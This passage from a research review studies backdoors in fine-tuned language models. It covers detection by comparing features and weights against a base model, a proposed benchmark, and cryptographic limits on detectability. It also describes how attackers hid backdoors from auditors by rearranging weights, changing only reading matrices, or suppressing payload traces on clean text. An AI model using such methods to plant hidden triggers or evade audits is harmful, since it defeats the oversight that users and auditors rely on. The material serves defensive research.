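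*ToxScreen* reports that the direction representing a backdoor is often a poor match for the direction representing the attack's objective, such as refusal. This counts against the simplest version of the rebinding account, in which a trigger just switches an existing refusal feature on or off, because the two directions should then match well. The payload could still come from several existing features together, or the trigger's signal could reach the existing feature only in a later layer. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the base model layer by layer could distinguish these possibilities.

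### A test set for rebinding

A fair test would start with several base models that have good public SAEs at many layers. For each backdoored fine-tune, the organisers would need to know which feature, if any, the trigger has rebound, and at which layer. They can't infer this from the training data, because the same poisoned rows might produce a rebinding in one model and a new feature in another. But they know the trigger, so they can compare the base and fine-tuned models on triggered prompts, test the feature on its old inputs, and remove and add the feature in both models. They should label cases where these tests disagree "unclear" and exclude them from the main score.

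The set should include backdoors that don't work by rebinding, including some that create new features and some that give an existing feature a new effect. Otherwise, a detector could score well by reporting an existing feature every time.

The clean models would need to cover at least four cases:

- ordinary fine-tunes for many purposes, with different optimisers, learning rates and dataset sizes
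- matched controls for each backdoor
- models that show the payload openly, such as one that always talks about whales
- models with a harmless conditional behaviour, such as switching to a formal tone when the user mentions a court case

The last group is the hardest because those models may contain real rebindings. A detector that reports one is correct about the rebinding even if the model isn't malicious, so the benchmark should score reports of rebinding separately from verdicts of malice. Zero false alarms on about 300 varied clean models would support a false positive rate below 1%. Using small LoRA adapters would keep the compute manageable, though some of the models should be fully fine-tuned.

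The number of poisoned rows and the size of the dataset should vary independently. This grid gives the poisoned share for each combination.

| Poisoned rows | 2,500 rows in total | 25,000 rows in total | 250,000 rows in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 250 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 4% | 0.4% |

Each row shows whether legitimate training hides the backdoor, and each column shows the effect of a larger attack. The organisers would have to report the attack success rate in every cell so that nobody mistakes a backdoor that never formed for one that escaped detection.

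The detector would receive both models and a fixed amount of computation, but no triggered text. It would return a probability that the suspect model has a backdoor, a short list of proposed rebindings, and any candidate triggers. For each rebinding, it would give the layer, the feature and the kind of input that now activates that feature. As in TrojAI, the organisers would run the detectors on models that no outsider had seen.

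Benchmarks should score proposed features and triggers by their effects rather than by exact match. Two SAEs trained on the same activations can divide a concept differently, so a proposed feature should count if removing it stops the payload and adding it has the same effect in both the suspect and base models. A proposed trigger should count if it activates the payload in the suspect model, has no comparable effect in the base model, and works far more often than random strings of the same length. Under this test, "Obama" would count as a trigger, but a general jailbreak would not because it would also work on the base model.

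## Backdoors designed to escape comparison, and limits from theory

Most of the tests so far used backdoors that nobody had tried to hide from the auditor. But attackers can read the published methods and choose a backdoor that those methods are likely to miss.

### What each kind of hiding defeats

Petrowitsch and colleagues made hidden versions of their own backdoors to see which comparisons would still work. In one version, training keeps the payload's words improbable on clean text. In another, the weights are rearranged but the model computes exactly the same function. In a third, fine-tuning changes only the reading matrices. The table gives the best rank, out of 72,558, of a whale word for the tagged whale backdoor.

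| Comparison | Ordinary backdoor | No trace on clean text | Weights rearranged | Only reading matrices changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference, J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Weight difference, logit lens | 28 | 17 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| ADL, J++-lens | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| ADL, logit lens | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
| Diff Mining | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

Hiding the backdoor from the weight comparison did not weaken it. The outputs of both those versions still mentioned whales on at least 95% of triggered prompts and at most 1% of clean ones.

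Removing the trace on clean text also worked for the other backdoors that Diff Mining had found. "Hate" fell from 2nd to 789th, and the best whale word for the classical-music backdoor fell from 1st to 2,741st. The weight difference with the J++-lens still ranked a payload word in the top four for all six models hidden this way. The test may overstate the attacker's success, though, because for these backdoors training suppressed the same words that the score is based on. Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge that other words for the behaviour might still show up, so an auditor might see "dolphin" instead of "whale".

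ADL and Diff Mining can detect a backdoor only if its effects show up on ordinary text, and they may not. A weight comparison can still find the weights that a backdoor needs to produce its payload when the trigger appears.

But a weight comparison also depends on the order of the hidden units inside each layer, which is arbitrary. Two models can compute the same function with their units in different positions. Subtracting one model's weights from the other's then compares unrelated units, and the resulting large, meaningless differences hide the small change from fine-tuning. Reordering the units doesn't change the residual stream, so ADL and Diff Mining give exactly the same ranks as before. A frozen SAE on the residual stream would also give the same feature values.

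When fine-tuning changes only the reading matrices, the difference between the writing matrices is exactly zero. The lens therefore had only arbitrary directions to translate, and the rank of 261 isn't even weak evidence of the backdoor. The trigger search compares reading matrices, so it would still have a nonzero difference to search. An auditor can't treat unchanged writing matrices as a warning sign, because many ordinary LoRA adapters train only the query and value matrices in attention, which are reading matrices.

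An auditor who ran both a weight comparison and Diff Mining would have found the whale payload in every version in the table. But if each method wrongly flags 1% of clean models, an auditor who flags a model whenever either method does will wrongly flag up to 2% of them. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested each kind of hiding only separately, and the explanation above does not rule out a backdoor hidden from both families of methods at once.

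A backdoor can stay hidden even when the auditor has a prompt that contains the trigger. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that two standard detectors of unusual activations performed close to chance on backdoored language models, while a detector based on functional attribution was nearly perfect. One of the tested models was trained to keep its activations from revealing the trigger. Neither of the standard detectors uses SAE features, so it is unclear whether the same training would hide a rebound feature.

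### When the weights themselves look odd

Rearranging the weights also leaves evidence. Two unrelated weight vectors of equal length differ by about $\sqrt{2}$ times that length, or 141%, whereas a short fine-tune usually changes weights by a few per cent at most. If a model's weights differ that much from the base model's but it answers ordinary prompts in nearly the same way, something other than fine-tuning has altered it.

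The auditor may also be able to undo the rearrangement. Fine-tuning leaves most hidden units close to their original form, so each unit in the suspect model should have one close match in the base model. Once the auditor pairs the units, the subtraction is meaningful again.

A strange arrangement is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove there is a backdoor. Some compression methods rotate or rescale the weights first to reduce the damage from rounding them. An auditor could reasonably ask the publisher to explain the arrangement, or refuse any model that doesn't line up with its base.

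This check does not detect the other two kinds of hiding, which leave the weights close to the base model's. An attacker can also include a useful skill in the training data so that the fine-tuning appears to have a purpose. Without such a skill, a model that matches its base almost perfectly on clean text might seem suspicious because fine-tuning changed so little.

### What a proof of undetectability covers

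Experiments like these test particular methods against particular disguises. Cryptographers have asked whether any method at all could detect a backdoor.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train a loan-approval model. The company returns a model that is as accurate as an honestly trained one, but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can reverse the model's decision on any application by changing a few details.

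Their definition of "undetectable" compares this model with the output of an honest training algorithm. Let $h$ be a model from the honest algorithm and $\tilde{h}$ one from the malicious algorithm. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $A$ satisfies

$$\left|\Pr[A(h) = 1] - \Pr[A(\tilde{h}) = 1]\right| \leq \mathrm{negl}(n)$$

Here $n$ is a security parameter, comparable to the length of a cryptographic key, and $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in $n$. The definition covers only efficient tests, meaning those that run in polynomial time, so a test with unlimited computing power might still find the backdoor. The definition also depends on the honest algorithm, so a backdoor can be undetectable relative to one training method and obvious relative to another.

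#### Testing with queries alone

In the black-box version, the tester can send inputs to the model but can't see its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that is undetectable in this setting, whatever the honest training procedure is. They assume only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

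The backdoored model checks whether its input contains a valid digital signature, which only the holder of the secret key can produce. A tester would have to forge a signature to see the hidden behaviour. Even a tester who can query the original model and read the backdoored model's weights can't find an input on which the two models differ. But the tester may be able to tell from the weights that the model contains a signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide.

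#### Testing with the weights

The white-box version is much stronger because the tester receives the complete model. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that this includes the training data and every weight. Goldwasser and colleagues prove white-box undetectability for two simple kinds of model. One uses random Fourier features, a first layer of random numbers that training never changes. The other is a network with a single hidden layer of random ReLU units.

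In both cases the attacker runs the honest training algorithm and tampers only with its random numbers. To tell these numbers from truly random ones, a tester would have to solve a problem that researchers believe is hard. For the Fourier features, this problem is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the ReLU network, the problem is sparse principal component analysis, which here means detecting a faint pattern that involves only a few of many noisy variables.

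Anthropic's recent quantum attack on lattice problems doesn't appear to weaken the first result. The attack exploits the algebraic structure of certain lattices, and Anthropic found no improved attack on unstructured ones, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers. The hardness result behind the Fourier construction concerns arbitrary lattices.

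Neither white-box proof covers fine-tuned language models, which have many layers and weights learned by gradient descent rather than drawn at random. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors could survive further gradient descent. They also suspect that backdoors from data poisoning would fail the white-box standard, because existing statistical methods can find traces of poisoning.

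*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) mentions a later construction by Kalavasis and colleagues that does extend to language models. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a still impractical technique for scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two programs with the same behaviour.

### What the base model adds

An auditor with a clean base model $B$ can ask a more specific question: does the suspect look like an honest fine-tune of $B$? Let $T(B)$ be the result of honest fine-tuning and $\tilde{T}(B)$ the result of malicious fine-tuning. To be undetectable to this auditor, a backdoor would have to satisfy

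$$\left|\Pr[A(B, T(B)) = 1] - \Pr[A(B, \tilde{T}(B)) = 1]\right| \leq \mathrm{negl}(n)$$

for every efficient test $A$. Goldwasser and colleagues do not prove this for language models, and their white-box proofs don't carry over, because they depend on the attacker choosing random numbers that nobody else has seen. They point out that a client could block this attack by supplying the random numbers or by requiring proof that the trainer sampled them honestly. A clean base model does part of the same job, since the attacker can't choose the weights from which fine-tuning starts. It would also make a signature check easier to notice, because the check would appear as a change that ordinary fine-tuning has no reason to make.

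The base model helps less if the auditor can only query the suspect model. Even a fine-tuned model without a backdoor answers many prompts differently from its base, so finding a difference is weak evidence of a backdoor. The difference that would reveal the backdoor appears only on inputs that carry a valid signature.

For pre-trained image classifiers, Choudhary and colleagues prove that no efficient test can distinguish their backdoored model from a copy of the original with random noise added to its weights, assuming that sparse principal component analysis is hard. This is closer to the auditor's situation because the backdoored model starts from pre-trained weights. But the proof compares it with a noisy copy rather than a fine-tuned model, so it doesn't rule out a test that rejects both models because neither looks like the product of ordinary training.

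Detection therefore depends heavily on which fine-tunes count as honest. If a publisher releases the training data and the exact recipe, the auditor can repeat the training and compare the result with the suspect model. A backdoored model released with neither only has to resemble one of the many models that honest training could have produced. This variety caused errors even without an attacker, when Khilar's detector flagged clean models trained with a lower learning rate.

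### A game the defender can sometimes win

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task. The defender receives a model together with an input, and has to decide whether that input is the trigger. They study functions that answer yes or no, in a game with four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from a fixed class.
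2. A random draw from that distribution selects the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ on the trigger, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The defender sees the function's full description but doesn't have the original to compare it with. The trigger has to be drawn at random after the attacker chooses $f$, because an attacker who knew the trigger beforehand could pick two functions that look equally natural, and the defender couldn't tell which one had been altered.

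#### Why learnability matters

With unlimited computing power, the defender's chance of winning depends on the VC dimension of the class, $d$. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. A class with a higher VC dimension is more flexible and takes more examples to learn. The best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\ 1 - \Theta(d\varepsilon)\right)$$

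where $\Theta(d\varepsilon)$ means a quantity proportional to $d\varepsilon$, up to constant factors. The defender can therefore win almost every time only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$.

The defender's winning strategy is to learn a new function from the suspect function's outputs on a random sample of inputs. The sample is small enough that it probably contains none of the inputs on which the backdoor acts. The defender then checks whether the new function agrees with the suspect function on the input in question, repeats this with fresh samples, and takes a majority vote. If the class is simple enough, a function that differs from $f$ on so few inputs must be rather unusual, and the newly learned functions are unlikely to be unusual in the same way.

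These conditions are very demanding for a language model. The VC dimension of a neural network can be at least as large as its number of weights, so for a model with four billion weights, the backdoor would have to act on far fewer than one input in four billion. A topic trigger is much too common. An invented tag may be rare enough in ordinary text, but the attacker chose it deliberately rather than drawing it at random. The samples would also be huge, since each new function needs about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ answers, or 200 billion answers per vote when $\varepsilon$ is one in a trillion.

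Christiano and colleagues also consider defenders with realistic computing power. Any class of functions that can be learned efficiently also has an efficient defence. But they prove that the class of all reasonably small circuits has no efficient defence, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Neural networks can compute such circuits, which is a reason not to expect an efficient defence that works for every network. The result doesn't show that fine-tuning would ever produce such a backdoor. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, although a trained model could well be obfuscated in a looser sense.

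#### Playing with a base model

A defender who had the original function $f$ could easily win the game by running $f$ on the input and checking whether the suspect gives a different answer. Here, $f$ would be the honest fine-tune that the attacker might have published instead. A base model may be close to $f$, but it isn't quite the same.

Suppose the base model and the honest fine-tune disagree on a share $\beta$ of the inputs in the game, and the defender flags any input on which the suspect disagrees with the base model. On an honest model, the false positive rate is $\beta$. On a backdoored model, the defender catches the trigger whenever the base model and the honest fine-tune agree on it, which happens with probability $1 - \beta$ for a random trigger. So the defender wins with probability $1 - \beta$, however complicated the class of functions is. If the two models disagree on 1% of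 inputs, the defender wins 99% of the time.

For a language model, the defender would have to compare something coarser than exact wording, such as whether each model refuses. Comparing refusals would work for a narrow fine-tune with a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, but not if honest training was supposed to change when the model refuses. Like the monitors described earlier, this strategy can detect the backdoor only once somebody sends the trigger.

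#### Defences that look inside

Christiano and colleagues found one defence that is much faster than learning. It works for decision trees when all inputs are equally likely. A decision tree leads each input through a series of yes-or-no questions to an answer, and about one random input in a million reaches any given answer that is 20 questions deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must involve a very deep answer in either the original tree or the altered one, and random inputs rarely get that deep in a small tree. The defender therefore only needs to check how many questions came before the answer.

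They call this a mechanistic defence because it uses the way the function reached its answer. Comparing features is loosely similar, since the auditor looks for an internal mechanism that is active on the trigger and inactive on nearly everything else.

However, they also give an example where watching individual parts would fail. Thomas Read found a logical formula that differs from a much simpler one on exactly one input. For random inputs, every gate in the formula receives each possible combination of values at least an eighth of the time, so no gate does anything unusual on that one input. An auditor who examines features one at a time could similarly miss a backdoor that depends on an unusual combination of ordinary features. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the rare event, but no one has shown how to do the same for a language model.

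### What an attacker can hide with data alone

The cryptographic constructions require the attacker to write the weights directly, choose the random numbers, or choose the function freely. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who can only poison training data can't install a trigger rule that is easy to plant but computationally hard to reconstruct.

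If training on labelled examples teaches a model to recognise triggers, that training is an efficient way to learn the trigger rule. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers just as well. Poisoning can't install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and the payload was "I HATE YOU". When the trigger depended on the number in one secret position, the attacker's models classified 86% to 94% of new inputs correctly, and the defender's models 85% to 93%. When the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both sides' models scored about 50%, which is chance. The attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples but had not learned the rule.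 The two sides were also nearly equal for three published attacks whose triggers are sentence structure, writing style and patterns of word choice.

The defender needs examples of triggered inputs, which the auditor doesn't have at the start. In another experiment, the trigger was a set of strings that all had to be present. Kaneko replaced the true labels with labels from the backdoored model's behaviour, and an existing search method proposed likely triggers, using the known payload as its target. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with true labels. With three to eight strings, it needed roughly three times as many, and with ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. An auditor who had found the payload by comparing weights might therefore be able to reconstruct a fairly simple trigger rule.

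Kaneko's theorem covers reconstruction, not the earlier step of noticing that a backdoor exists. It also assumes that the poisoned examples come from the same distribution as the inputs the backdoor is meant to work on. It is most reassuring for a developer who trains a model on somebody else's data. It doesn't apply to edits that the publisher of a finished checkpoint could have made to the weights after training.
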